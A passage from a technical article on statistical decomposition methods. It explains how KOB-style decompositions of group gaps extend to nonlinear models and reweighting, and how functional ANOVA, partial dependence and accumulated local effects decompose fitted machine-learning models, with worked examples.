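| Full-time experience | not divided | −2.10 | −0.96 |
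| Part-time experience | not divided | −4.44 | −4.48 |
| Intercepts | not divided | 13.07 | 2.39 |

The methods agree closely on the explained part, but education contributes four times as much to the unexplained part in the linear model as in the logit one, because the two models measure its effect on different scales. In the logit models, a year of education adds nearly the same amount to a man's score (0.136) as to a woman's (0.123). But more men than women are supervisors, and the logistic curve is steeper at the men's rate, so the extra year raises the probability by roughly 3.2 points for a man and 2.1 for a woman. The linear model treats this difference of about one point per year as a difference in the return to education and multiplies it by women's average of 12.9 years. The logit model attributes most of it to the intercepts.

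So whether education benefits men more depends partly on whether the benefit is measured in probabilities or in scores. The data give no reason to prefer either scale, and a larger sample would not change that. Neither of education's unexplained contributions is statistically distinguishable from zero in this sample. Both columns also have the zero-point problem, because education is counted from zero years in each.

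Linear probability models remain common for binary outcomes. They are the default in oaxaca, a widely used program for these decompositions, and their contributions add up without pairing, rescaling or a choice of order. Giesecke and Jann see no obvious reason why Yun's approximation should be better than a linear probability model, which is also an approximation and tends to fail in the same circumstances. They also mention putting average marginal effects, the average changes in probability per unit of each covariate, into the linear formulas, but those contributions do not add up to the gap.

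A logit model with an indicator for every combination of categories reproduces the observed rate in each cell, as a linear regression does. The choice between the two models matters only when they must be used to estimate rates that the observed cells do not provide.

### Counts, censored amounts and ordered categories

Predicting first and averaging afterwards works for any outcome whose mean the model can predict. Bauer and Sinning turned this into a general formula in 2008. Sinning, Hahn and Bauer (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for nonlinear regression models*, explain it and supply a program that covers fourteen kinds of regression. The formula is the two-part identity from the first section, with the fitted model's predictions in place of f_H and f_K. From one model to the next, only the expression for a person's predicted mean changes:

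| Outcome | Model | Predicted mean at score s |
|---|---|---|
| Count, such as visits to a doctor | Poisson | e^s |
| Amount recorded as zero when it would be negative | Tobit | s × Φ(s/σ) + σ × φ(s/σ) |
| Ordered categories, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on | Ordered logit | Σ (category number × its probability) |

In the Tobit row, Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The Tobit model is for censored outcomes, where any value beyond a limit is recorded as the limit itself. An ordinary regression treats these recorded limits as true values and gets the slopes wrong. In simulations with censored outcomes, the method in *Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for Tobit models* (Bauer and Sinning, 2010) gave more reliable results than the linear decomposition.

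Some of these models require decisions that a linear regression does not. The predicted mean in a Tobit model depends on σ, so if σ differs between the groups, the analyst must decide which group's σ to use in the counterfactual mean. With ordered categories, the formula treats the category numbers as amounts, so numbering the top category 5 instead of 3 would change the gap itself.

Like logit predictions, Poisson predictions average to each group's observed mean if the model has an intercept, so the parts add up exactly to the observed gap. In other models, such as Tobit, the average prediction can differ from the observed mean, and the parts add up to the gap between average predictions. The formula is less detailed than Fairlie's or Yun's. Sinning and colleagues state that their program does not separate the contributions of individual covariates and leave that to future work. Analysts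 who want these contributions have to add a rule for dividing the totals, such as Yun's shares.

All of these models still fix the shape of the relationship in advance. They pass a linear score through an increasing curve, so unless the analyst enters extra terms, the predicted mean can rise or fall with a covariate, but not both. In the squared-covariate example from the start of this section, the outcomes are 1 and 4, which could be counts, so an analyst might reasonably choose a Poisson regression on X. By symmetry, the coefficient on X is zero in both groups. The model therefore predicts 1.75 for everyone in one group and 3.25 for everyone in the other, and the whole gap of 1.5 is unexplained, as it was with a straight line. If the analyst enters X² instead, the Poisson model fits every outcome in both groups exactly, and the whole gap is explained.

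## Replacing covariate distributions directly, and why the order matters

The linear and Poisson regressions failed in the squared-covariate example because both gave f_H the wrong shape. An analyst can avoid modelling f_H by weighting H's members so that their covariate distribution matches K's. The weighted average of their observed outcomes is then the counterfactual mean, E_K[f_H(X)].

In that example, the absolute value of X is 2 for a quarter of H and three quarters of K, so each of these members of H gets a weight of 3. It is 1 for three quarters of H and a quarter of K, so the rest of H gets a weight of 1/3. Their outcomes are 4 and 1, and the weighted mean is

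¼ × 3 × 4 + ¾ × ⅓ × 1 = 3.25

This equals K's actual mean, so the explained part is the whole gap of 1.5 and the unexplained part is zero. The calculation uses H's outcomes but not the rule Y = X² that produced them.

With a single categorical covariate, reweighting is the same as demographic standardization. At hospital H, mild patients get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and severe patients get 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which turns H's death rate of 6% into the counterfactual 4% from the first section.

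### Weights from the probability of group membership

With twenty covariates, hardly any two people share a profile, so an analyst cannot compare the groups' shares cell by cell. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, got around this with Bayes' rule. The weight for covariates x is the frequency of x in K divided by its frequency in H:

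w(x) = P(x | K) / P(x | H)

By Bayes' rule, P(x | K) = P(K | x) × P(x) / P(K), and likewise for H. The frequency of x in the pooled data, P(x), cancels out:

w(x) = [P(K | x) / P(H | x)] × [P(H) / P(K)]

P(K | x) is the probability that someone with covariates x belongs to K. It is one number per person, however many covariates there are, and a single logit or probit model of group membership can estimate it. The second ratio corrects for group sizes. If K had twice as many members as H in the squared-covariate example, the odds of belonging to K at an absolute value of 2 would be 6 to 1, and multiplying by ½ would again give a weight of 3.

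Weighting H's outcomes in this way gives the counterfactual mean because

E_K[f_H(X)] = Σ P(x | K) × f_H(x) = Σ P(x | H) × w(x) × f_H(x) = E_H[w(X) × Y]

The last step holds because f_H(x) is simply the mean outcome of H's members with covariates x. In practice, the analyst:

1. pools the two groups and fits a logit or probit model of membership in K, with powers and products of the covariates where necessary;
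2. computes w for each member of H from the predicted probabilities;
3. averages H's outcomes using these weights.

DiNardo and colleagues studied why wage inequality in the United States grew between 1979 and 1988, so their groups were workers in each of those two years. Among men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, the share of union workers fell from 47% to 35%. To find what 1988 wages would have looked like at the 1979 level of unionization, they gave each union worker in the 1988 sample a weight of 0.47/0.35, or about 1.34, and each non-union worker a weight of 0.53/0.65, or about 0.82. Because the weights don't depend on wages, the same weights can be used to calculate a counterfactual mean, variance or percentile, or the entire curve of the wage distribution, which DiNardo and colleagues plotted.

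Reweighting still requires a model of group membership, which can be misspecified just as a model of the outcome can. Suppose the analyst in the squared-covariate example fits a logit of membership on X. Members of K are as common at −2 as at 2, so the slope is zero. If the groups are the same size, every weight is 1, the counterfactual mean stays at 1.75, and the whole gap is again unexplained. Including X² or an indicator for each value of X in the logit fixes this. When covariates take only a few values, DiNardo and colleagues consider a full set of indicators the best choice.

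A membership model has the advantage that the analyst can check it without looking at the outcome, by comparing the covariates of the weighted group H with those of K. In the failed version, the mean of X would match, since it is zero in both groups, but the mean of X² would be 1.75 in one and 3.25 in the other. The weights can become very large where nearly everyone with a given profile belongs to K, which is a symptom of limited overlap.

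### Defining the counterfactual before estimating it

Predicting from H's outcome model and reweighting H's members are two ways of estimating the same number, but we can only say this if we define that number without referring to either method. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, the working-paper version of a 2011 handbook chapter, complained that most of the literature had gone straight to estimation procedures without establishing what they estimate and under what assumptions.

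They start from two functions, m_H and m_K, which determine a person's outcome in each group from the covariates and from characteristics the analyst does not observe. The counterfactual outcomes are those that K's members would have under m_H. An analyst can recover their mean from data under three assumptions:

- H's function would stay as it is if it also applied to K's members.
- The groups overlap, in unobserved characteristics as well as covariates.
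- Among people with the same covariates, the unobserved characteristics have the same distribution in both groups. Statisticians call this condition ignorability.

The unexplained part then reflects only the difference between m_H and m_K, and the explained part reflects only the difference in people's characteristics.

The first assumption rules out effects on the wider economy. If unions disappeared, the pay of workers who had never belonged to one would probably change too, so today's non-union wages are a poor estimate of what union members would then earn. DiNardo and colleagues had already conceded this point, calling it "a misuse of language" to describe their result as the wages that would have prevailed with the workforce of 1979, because the calculation holds the 1988 wage schedule fixed.

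Ignorability allows an omitted variable to be correlated with the covariates, as long as its distribution given the covariates is the same in both groups. The two-part split can therefore be correct even when a slope is badly biased as an estimate of a covariate's effect. Suppose pay in both groups is 10, plus 2 for a degree, plus an amount for ability that averages 3 among graduates and 0 among everyone else. A regression that omits ability gives a degree a coefficient of 5 instead of 2. But it still predicts the mean pay of graduates and non-graduates correctly in each group, so the unexplained part is zero, as it should be when pay is set the same way in both groups. If 20% of H and 40% of K have degrees, the explained part is 1, of which 0.4 comes from the degrees themselves and 0.6 from the higher average ability of graduates.

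The split does go wrong if ability is correlated with having a degree in one group but not in the other. Fortin and colleagues describe several ways something like this could happen. Women who take paid work may differ from other women in unrecorded ways that have no parallel among men. Workers may end up in union jobs because of skills that are not in the data. People who expect discrimination may put in less effort than others with the same education. Ignorability also fails in the health department example from the first section if patients with the same recorded severity are not equally ill.

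With H as the reference group, the unexplained part is the average difference, over K's members, between their outcome in K and the outcome they would have had in H. If belonging to K is the treatment, this is the average treatment effect on the treated, which researchers estimate when they evaluate training programs or medical treatments. Fortin and colleagues could therefore borrow estimators and proofs from the literature on treatment effects. They recommend reweighting for the two-part split even when only the mean is of interest, partly because that literature had shown it to be statistically efficient. They do not claim that decompositions are causal in general, and they note that the comparison with a treatment is harder to make for sex than for union membership.

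Later work has separated definition from estimation. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) define both counterfactual means for whole populations before discussing which regression, linear or not, should supply the predictions.

Because the methods share a definition, they can be used to check each other. Giesecke and Jann suggest using reweighting to detect a misspecified regression. In the squared-covariate example, a straight line gives a counterfactual mean of 1.75 and correct weights give 3.25, which suggests that one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because an analyst who enters only X in both the regression and the membership model gets the same incorrect mean of 1.75 from each.

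### Switching covariates in sequence

Reweighting on all covariates at once gives only the total explained part. To divide that total among the covariates, we need intermediate steps in which some covariates have K's distribution and others still have H's, as in Fairlie's method for logit models.

Suppose that in both groups weekly earnings are hours worked, x1, times hourly pay, x2, so f = x1 × x2. Within each group, hours and pay are independent, so mean earnings are mean hours times mean pay. In convenient units, these two means are (1, 1) in H and (2, 3) in K. Mean earnings are then 1 in H and 6 in K. Because f is the same in both groups, differences in hours and pay explain the entire gap of 5.

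If hours switch first, mean earnings go from 1 × 1 = 1 to 2 × 1 = 2, and then to 2 × 3 = 6 when pay switches. Hours contribute 1 and pay contributes 4. If pay switches first, mean earnings go from 1 to 1 × 3 = 3 and then to 6, so hours contribute 3 and pay contributes 2. Hours therefore account for a fifth or three fifths of the gap, depending on the order.

An extra hour is worth the hourly pay, which is 1 before pay switches and 3 afterwards. The two covariates interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The amount that depends on the order is the product of the two differences, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 2, and it is attributed to whichever covariate switches second.

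If the model is additive, f = g1(x1) + g2(x2), the order doesn't change how much each variable contributes to the gap in means. Switching the distribution of x1 leaves the mean of g2(x2) unchanged, so x1 contributes E_K[g1(x1)] − E_H[g1(x1)] whether it is switched first or second. This holds even if g1 is non-linear. A logit model is additive in its score but not in its probabilities, which is why a degree contributed either 10.1 or 38.1 points to computer ownership in the previous section.

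Choosing a different reference group would not help with the earnings example, because f is the same in both groups. But the two problems are related, because taking H as the reference group amounts to switching the covariates first and the conditional expectation second, and taking K reverses that order.

The analyst can also treat every covariate alike instead of switching them in sequence. One way is to switch each covariate separately, starting from H each time. Another is to measure what each adds after all the others have switched. Fortin and colleagues propose the second for reweighting, comparing the result of weighting on all covariates with the result of weighting on all but one.

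| Rule | Hours | Pay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours first, then pay | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pay first, then hours | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Each on its own | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each after the other | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The last two rules do not depend on an order, but their contributions do not add up to the explained part. One rule omits the interaction and the other counts it twice, so their totals are off by 2 in opposite directions. Averaging over all orders gives 2 for hours and 3 for pay, which do add up to the explained part.

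In real data, the order can matter a lot for some covariates and little for others. Giesecke and Jann tried two orders in their decomposition of the gap in supervisory jobs between German men and women. Education contributed −0.79 percentage points to the explained part when it switched first and −0.21 when it switched last. Repeating the first order with new random subsamples changed education's contribution by only 0.003 points. Part-time experience had the largest contribution of the three covariates, and it changed only from about 3.8 points to 3.5 between the two orders.

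DiNardo and colleagues also reversed their sequence, which began with the minimum wage and unions and ended with supply and demand. The decline of unions accounted for 14.3% of the increase in the standard deviation of men's log wages in the original order and 21% in the reverse order. The minimum wage's share fell. They explain that if demand for low-skilled work had held up, fewer workers in 1988 would have earned so little that a higher minimum affected them. Unions and the minimum wage together accounted for roughly 38% in either order, which supports the paper's main conclusion about labor market institutions but provides less evidence about each institution separately.

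Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one order. Fortin and colleagues cite a study of young people's outcomes in which Altonji, Bharadwaj and Lange argued for considering race and sex before test scores and education, because those come later in life. Without such a reason, the order is arbitrary. Sequential reweighting is still used, and according to RDocumentation, the R package ddecompose can divide the explained part this way.

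### Covariates that depend on each other

The earnings example also assumed that hours and pay were independent. When covariates are related, it is no longer obvious what switching only one of them means.

Suppose that in both groups 40% of manufacturing workers and 10% of other workers belong to a union, but manufacturing employs half of H and a fifth of K. The overall union share is then 25% in H and 16% in K. DiNardo and colleagues replace one group's probability of union membership, given the other covariates, with the other group's. Those probabilities are the same in both groups here, so unions contribute nothing and the whole difference is attributed to industry.

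Weighting H to match K's overall union share would be simpler, but it would also change the industry mix. Union members in H would get a weight of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 and other workers 0.84/0.75 = 1.12, and the share of manufacturing would fall from 50% to about 46%. Part of the effect of industry would then count as an effect of unions. Fortin and colleagues reject unconditional reweighting for this reason.

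*Decomposing the Composition Effect* (Rothe, 2015) presents a way to change the distribution of one covariate without changing those of the others. The method separates each covariate's own distribution, called its marginal distribution, from the dependence between covariates. A copula, the joint distribution of people's ranks, describes that dependence. To give H the hours of K, we find each member's rank in hours within H and assign the hours at the same rank in K. For example, someone at H's 70th percentile gets the hours at K's 70th percentile. Pay does not change, and people who worked relatively long hours still do.

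Rothe splits the explained part into a direct contribution for each covariate, interaction effects between two or more marginal distributions, and a dependence effect for the difference between the copulas. To see how this works, suppose that hours and pay have the same means as before and that their distributions otherwise have the same shape in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. They are still independent in H, but in K their correlation is 0.5. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so mean earnings in K are now 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 6.5, and the gap of 5.5 consists of:

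| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of hours | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Direct contribution of pay | 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 | 2 |
| Interaction of hours and pay | 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 − 2 | 2 |
| Dependence | 6.5 − 6 | 0.5 |

Two amounts now have their own lines because they can't be attributed to hours or pay alone: the interaction, which had gone to whichever covariate was switched second, and the half unit that arises because people with higher pay in K tend to work longer hours.

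An additive model would have no such terms for the mean, and in a linear regression the direct contributions are the explained terms of the ordinary KOB decomposition. But Rothe, like DiNardo and colleagues, was interested in the whole distribution of wages. Among American men, the median real wage was about the same in 2005 as in 1985, while the 90th percentile had risen by about 20%. Measures of spread can't always be divided between individual covariates, even in the simplest additive model. In the working-paper version, Rothe (2012) considers an outcome that is the sum of two covariates and an independent error. Its variance includes the term 2ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the covariates and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and this term can't be assigned unambiguously to either covariate.

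Rothe's components still involve some choices. If the standard deviations of hours and pay were 2 in K instead of 1, a correlation of 0.5 would add 0.5 to mean earnings at H's standard deviations but 2 at K's, so the size of the dependence effect would depend on whether the marginal distributions or the copula switched first. The direct contributions also measure something different from the conditional method of DiNardo and colleagues. In the manufacturing example, unions would have a direct contribution as long as membership affects wages, because the overall union share is lower in K.

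If a covariate is categorical, such as union membership, people in the same category have tied ranks, so the data do not fully determine the copula. Rothe shows that the copula becomes unique if we assume that a continuous, unobserved variable determines the category. For example, workers might join a union when their inclination to do so exceeds some threshold.

The method does not divide the unexplained part, which Rothe considers impossible for general non-linear functions with interactions. Even in the explained part, the number of components grows quickly with the number of covariates. Two covariates give four components, as in the table, but ten give 1,024, of which 1,013 are interactions. An analyst who wants a single figure for each covariate still has to decide how to allocate the interactions among the covariates.

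## How functional decompositions explain a single fitted model

An analyst who replaces a linear regression with a random forest or a neural network often gets better predictions but loses the coefficients. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and no single number in it gives the effect of schooling on income. A functional decomposition recovers this kind of information by writing the fitted function as a constant, plus a function of each covariate alone, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

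f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jl(x_j, x_l) + …

The functions of one covariate are main effects, which the analyst can plot as curves. Terms that involve two or more covariates are interactions. With d covariates there are 2^d terms, including the constant, but most people look only at the main effects and pairwise interactions.

Statisticians developed functional decompositions for one function and one population. The decompositions show how predictions vary with the covariates while the conditional expectation function stays fixed. Quintero and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper that how predictions vary is a different question from why two groups have different means.

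More than one set of terms can satisfy the equation above. In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, a talk at the university hospital in Göttingen, Schmid (2026) gives the example f = x1 + x1 × x2. The main effect of x1 could be x1 and the interaction x1 × x2, or the main effect could be 0.5 × x1 and the interaction 0.5 × x1 + x1 × x2. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, warn that two analysts could therefore give contradictory accounts of the same model. Each method needs a rule for choosing one set of terms, and the rules differ mainly in how they average over the covariates.

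### The Hoeffding-Sobol recursion

The oldest rule goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, and Ilya Sobol' later made it a standard tool for studying computer simulations. It assumes that the covariates are independent and builds the terms from the smallest to the largest:

1. The constant is the mean of f over all the covariates.
2. For the main effect of x_j, hold x_j at a given value, average f over the other covariates and subtract the constant.
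3. For a pair, hold both covariates, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two main effects.
4. Continue with larger sets, each time subtracting the terms for all the smaller sets they contain.

Take f = x1 × x2, where the covariates have means a and b. The constant is the mean of the product, ab. Averaging over x2 while holding x1 gives b × x1, and subtracting ab leaves b(x1 − a). In the same way, the main effect of x2 is a(x2 − b). The interaction is whatever remains:

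x1x2 − ab − b(x1 − a) − a(x2 − b) = (x1 − a)(x2 − b)

In the earlier earnings example, x1 was hours worked and x2 hourly pay, with means of 2 and 3 in group K. Someone in K who works 4 hours at an hourly pay of 5 earns 20. The constant accounts for 6 of this, hours for 3 × 2 = 6, pay for 2 × 2 = 4 and the interaction for 2 × 2 = 4. The main effect of hours is the person's extra hours multiplied by average pay, and the interaction is the additional amount they earn because those extra hours are better paid than average.

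An interaction built this way averages zero over each of its covariates, whatever the values of the others. If the covariates are independent, all the terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of f. If hours and pay both have a standard deviation of 1, the variances are 9 for hours, 4 for pay and 1 for the interaction, totalling 14. The decomposition is called functional ANOVA, or FANOVA, because this split resembles the classical analysis of variance. The proportions, here 64%, 29% and 7%, are called Sobol' indices.

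For a linear function, the main effect of a covariate is its slope times its distance from the mean, b_j(x_j − m_j). The recursion therefore puts every covariate's zero at the population average, which resolves the zero-point problem of the detailed KOB decomposition. But the terms then change with the population. If mean pay rose from 3 to 4, the main effect of hours would change from 3(x1 − 2) to 4(x1 − 2), even though earnings would still be hours times pay. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2018), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, note that the decomposition is unique only once the analyst assigns one distribution to the covariates.

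*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline version that sets the covariates outside the chosen set to fixed reference values instead of averaging over them. With the means as the baseline, the product x1 × x2 has the same four terms as before. With a baseline of zero hours and zero pay, the constant and both main effects are zero, and the interaction is the entire function.

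### Partial dependence and combinations that never occur

Partial dependence plots, the most widely used plots of main effects, come from a 2001 paper by Jerome Friedman. To draw one for x1, the analyst gives everyone in the data the same value of x1, leaves their other covariates unchanged, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. These are the averages in step 2 of the recursion before the subtraction.

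Quintero and colleagues leave partial dependence out of their 2025 study because the plots do not form an additive decomposition. In the earnings example, the two curves are 3 × x1 and 2 × x2, which give 12 + 10 = 22 for the person who earns 20. The same averages can form a decomposition if one subtracts the lower-order terms and includes the interactions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) constructs one in which each partial dependence curve equals the main effect plus the constant.

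A more serious problem arises when covariates are related, because giving everyone the same x1 creates people who could hardly exist. Suppose a model predicts hourly pay from age and work experience, and the data contain equal numbers of people in three of the four possible cells:

| | Up to 20 years of experience | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 10 | nobody; the model predicts v |
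| 35 or over | 12 | 20 |

The data do not determine v. A linear model without an interaction would predict 18, while a more flexible model might predict 30. Giles Hooker warned in *Diagnosing extrapolation* (2004) that flexible predictors "are not controlled at points of extrapolation", and that models nearly always learn from highly correlated data that cover a very small part of the space of possible covariate values.

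Two thirds of the people have up to 20 years of experience. The partial dependence curve is therefore ⅔ × 12 + ⅓ × 20 for older workers and ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × v for younger ones, a difference of 8 − v/3. If v is 18, being older adds 2 to pay, but if v is 30, it subtracts 2. The two models make identical predictions for everyone in the data but have opposite age effects.

### Functional ANOVA with a uniform distribution and with the data's

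Hooker's 2004 version of functional ANOVA for machine-learning models averages over a uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to every combination of values within the covariates' ranges. The covariates are independent under this distribution, so the recursion applies, and the terms do not depend on which combinations are common. The decomposition can help show how far a complicated model can be simplified. *Understanding functions by sampling, part I* (2012), a set of lecture slides, relates Hooker's work to a measure called "superset importance", which adds the variance of an interaction to the variances of all larger interactions that contain it. If the sum is small, the analyst can delete all of these interactions without changing the predictions much.

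The empty cell in the pay example has even more influence here than in the partial dependence plot. It counts for half of the average for younger workers instead of a third, so the age effect is 11 − v/2, which is 2 if v is 18 and −4 if v is 30. With many related covariates, a uniform average can consist mostly of combinations that nobody in the data has.

Hooker's *Generalized functional ANOVA diagnostics for high-dimensional functions of dependent variables* (2007) therefore weights the decomposition by the distribution of the data, so regions of very low probability have little influence on the result, however strange the model's predictions are there.

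The recursion does not work unchanged with this weighting. Suppose that f = x1 + x2, where both covariates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Among people with a given x1, the average of x2 is 0.5 × x1, so the average of f is 1.5 × x1. The main effects are therefore 1.5 × x1 and 1.5 × x2. To make the components sum to f, the recursion has to add an interaction of −0.5 × x1 − 0.5 × x2, even though x1 and x2 do not interact in f.

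The 2007 version defines all the terms jointly, as the solution of a least-squares problem. Write g_S for the term that belongs to a set of covariates S. The terms minimize

E[ ( f(X) − Σ g_S(X_S) )² ]

subject to the condition that

E[ g_S(X_S) × h(X_V) ] = 0

for every smaller set V contained in S and every function h of the covariates in V. Taking the expectations over a uniform distribution gives the 2004 version, and taking them over the distribution of the data gives the 2007 version.

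The minimum is always zero, because the term for the full set of covariates can absorb anything the other terms leave over. So the second line, called hierarchical orthogonality, determines the terms. It stops an interaction from containing anything that a function of fewer of its own covariates could predict. The condition has to hold for every function h, not only for the smaller terms, because otherwise we could satisfy it by setting every main effect to zero and leaving the whole function in the interaction.

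Hierarchical orthogonality does not require the main effects of different covariates to be uncorrelated. In the last example, the terms x1 and x2 satisfy this condition without an interaction term, even though they are correlated. When the covariates are independent, the solution is the same as the recursion's.

In the pay example, weighting the cells by the data gives the empty cell a weight of zero. A base of 10, plus 2 for being 35 or over and 8 for having more than 20 years of experience, fits the three occupied cells exactly. The interaction is therefore zero in those cells, and v does not affect the decomposition.

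| Method | Age effect | If v = 18 | If v = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 8 − v/3 | 2 | −2 |
| FANOVA, uniform distribution | 11 − v/2 | 2 | −4 |
| FANOVA, data's distribution | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 2007 version is difficult to compute because it requires an estimate of the joint distribution of all the covariates, which is hard to obtain when there are many, and because its terms have to be solved for simultaneously. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich and colleagues present a simpler procedure for models made of decision trees, whose terms can be stored as tables. The algorithm takes a row or column of an interaction table, subtracts its weighted average from every entry and adds that average to the corresponding main effect. It repeats this until every row and column has a weighted average of zero, then moves the averages of the main effects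 into the intercept in the same way. The model's predictions never change, but the decomposition depends on the weights, so the analyst still has to choose a distribution.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a different way of staying close to the data. Apley and Jingyu Zhu published the journal version in 2020. The method, accumulated local effects or ALE, averages small changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. For one covariate x_j, the analyst:

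1. divides its range into intervals, usually with about the same number of people in each;
2. predicts the outcome of each person in an interval twice, with x_j at the upper end and at the lower end, leaving the person's other covariates unchanged;
3. averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval;
4. adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest;
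5. subtracts a constant so that the finished curve averages zero over the data.

With very narrow intervals, this becomes

f_j,ALE(x_j) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z ] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the bottom of the covariate's range to x_j. The expectation covers only people whose x_j is close to z, so the model never has to predict far from the data. Quintero and colleagues use a simpler formula in their 2025 paper that averages over everyone's other covariates. The two formulas agree when the covariates are independent.

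Averaging predictions among people with similar x_j would also stay close to the data, but it would mix in the effects of other covariates. If f = x1 + x2² and the covariates are correlated, people with high x1 also have unusual values of x2, which affect their average prediction. ALE takes the difference between two predictions for the same person, so the person's x2² cancels out. Apley shows that for any additive function, ALE returns the correct curve for each covariate up to a constant.

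Apley tested this on 200 simulated observations in which x1 and x2 rose together almost along a straight line, with Y = x1 + x2². A decision tree with 100 end nodes fitted the data well. Its partial dependence curve for x1 was much too high at low values of x1, because it used the tree's predictions for combinations of low x1 and high x2, which did not occur in the data. The ALE curves were close to the true effects for both covariates.

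The second test added noise to Y and repeated the analysis with 50 new datasets and a small neural network. In cross-validation, the network explained about 97% of the variance in Y, nearly the most that the noise allowed. Its partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be of much use in many of the 50 runs, while the ALE curves were close to the truth in every run. Extrapolation can therefore distort a partial dependence plot even when the model predicts accurately on data like those used to fit it.

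The problem may not arise in real data. Apley also fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to census records of 30,162 Americans to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The partial dependence and ALE plots were nearly identical, but ALE was faster to compute. An ALE curve needs two predictions per person however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve needs one per person for every point on the curve. Plotting the interaction between age and weekly hours took 15 seconds with ALE and 35 minutes with partial dependence.

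For an interaction between two covariates, ALE divides their plane into rectangles and measures how the effect of moving one covariate across a rectangle changes when the other moves across it too. It accumulates these second differences and removes the main effects they still contain. Repeating this for larger sets of covariates gives terms that add up exactly to f, so ALE is a full decomposition as well as a kind of plot. An interaction can mislead when read without the main effects. In the census model, the interaction between age and hours falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds when hours go from 35 to 80 a week. When the main effect of hours is added, the log-odds of a high income rise by about 0.6.

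The ALE curve from 8 to 18 years of schooling adds up the effects of small steps, each measured on different people. This is a weakness when schooling interacts with other covariates, because the total may not equal the effect of ten more years of schooling for any one person.

### Where the methods disagree

The methods give different main effects when covariates are correlated and interact. The table shows the main effect of x1 when both covariates are standard normal (bell-shaped, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and have a correlation of 0.5. Each curve is centred to average zero.

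| Method | f = x1 + x2 | f = x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average among people with the same x1 | 1.5 × x1 | 0.5 × (x1² − 1) |
| Partial dependence | x1 | 0 |
| FANOVA, data's distribution | x1 | 0.4 × (x1² − 1) |
| ALE | x1 | 0.25 × (x1² − 1) |

For the sum, only the first method goes wrong. For the product, each method has a different answer. Partial dependence is flat because x2 averages zero over the whole population, so a change in x1 makes no difference on average. The other curves are U-shaped because people with a high x1 tend to have a positive x2, so raising x1 further raises their product, while for people with a low x1 it tends to do the opposite. (Apley prints an ALE curve twice as steep for this function, but the definition gives the one in the table.)

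Apley doubts that main effects mean much in such a case and advises against interpreting them without the interaction. All four rows describe the same function correctly once the interactions are included, so comparing predictions can't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst has to decide whether a main effect should describe how the function changes when only x1 changes, or should also reflect which values of x2 usually occur with x1.

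Apley cites a 1995 dissertation in which Charles Roosen preferred the first. Roosen suggested treating the covariates as independent even when they are not, to separate a covariate's direct effect from effects that reach the prediction through related covariates. The aim is reasonable, but treating the covariates as independent brings back the extrapolation. In the pay example, the model would have to predict pay for a 30-year-old with 25 years of experience.

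### Recent versions

Most work since 2024 accepts that there are several decompositions and tries to make the choice among them explicit or the computation easier. In a 2025 conference paper, Fumagalli and colleagues classify explanation methods by how they average out the other covariates and how much of the interactions they credit to each covariate. For the averaging, they distinguish the baseline version, a marginal version that matches partial dependence, and a conditional version that averages among people with the same values of the covariates of interest. For the interactions, a method can, for example, divide each one equally among its covariates, as Shapley values do. The conditional version of Fumagalli and colleagues uses the recursion, so it gives the first row of the table and differs from Hooker's 2007 decomposition, although both use the data's distribution.

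The choice between marginal and conditional averages also affects how covariates are ranked. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that importance measures based on these averages often give "drastically different results" when covariates are highly correlated, and proposes basing the measures on ALE instead. ALE plots are still routinely used. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a prediction method based on readable rules, uses them with 20 intervals per covariate to show how each covariate changes the predicted logarithm of a patient's relative risk over time.

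Other researchers have returned to least squares. *midr* (2025) describes Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which limits how many variables each term can include, for example to two, and fits the terms to capture as much of the model's variation as possible. A single remainder contains the rest. Such a decomposition always exists, but it may not be unique.

Köhler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), whose article is the basis for Schmid's talk, replace hierarchical orthogonality with stacked orthogonality. This requires the sum of all pairwise terms to be uncorrelated with the sum of all main effects, the sum of all three-way terms to be uncorrelated with the sums at lower levels, and so on. The model's variance then splits into one share per level. Schmid calls the combined share of the main effects and pairwise terms the model's degree of interpretability, because people can inspect these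 terms in a plot.

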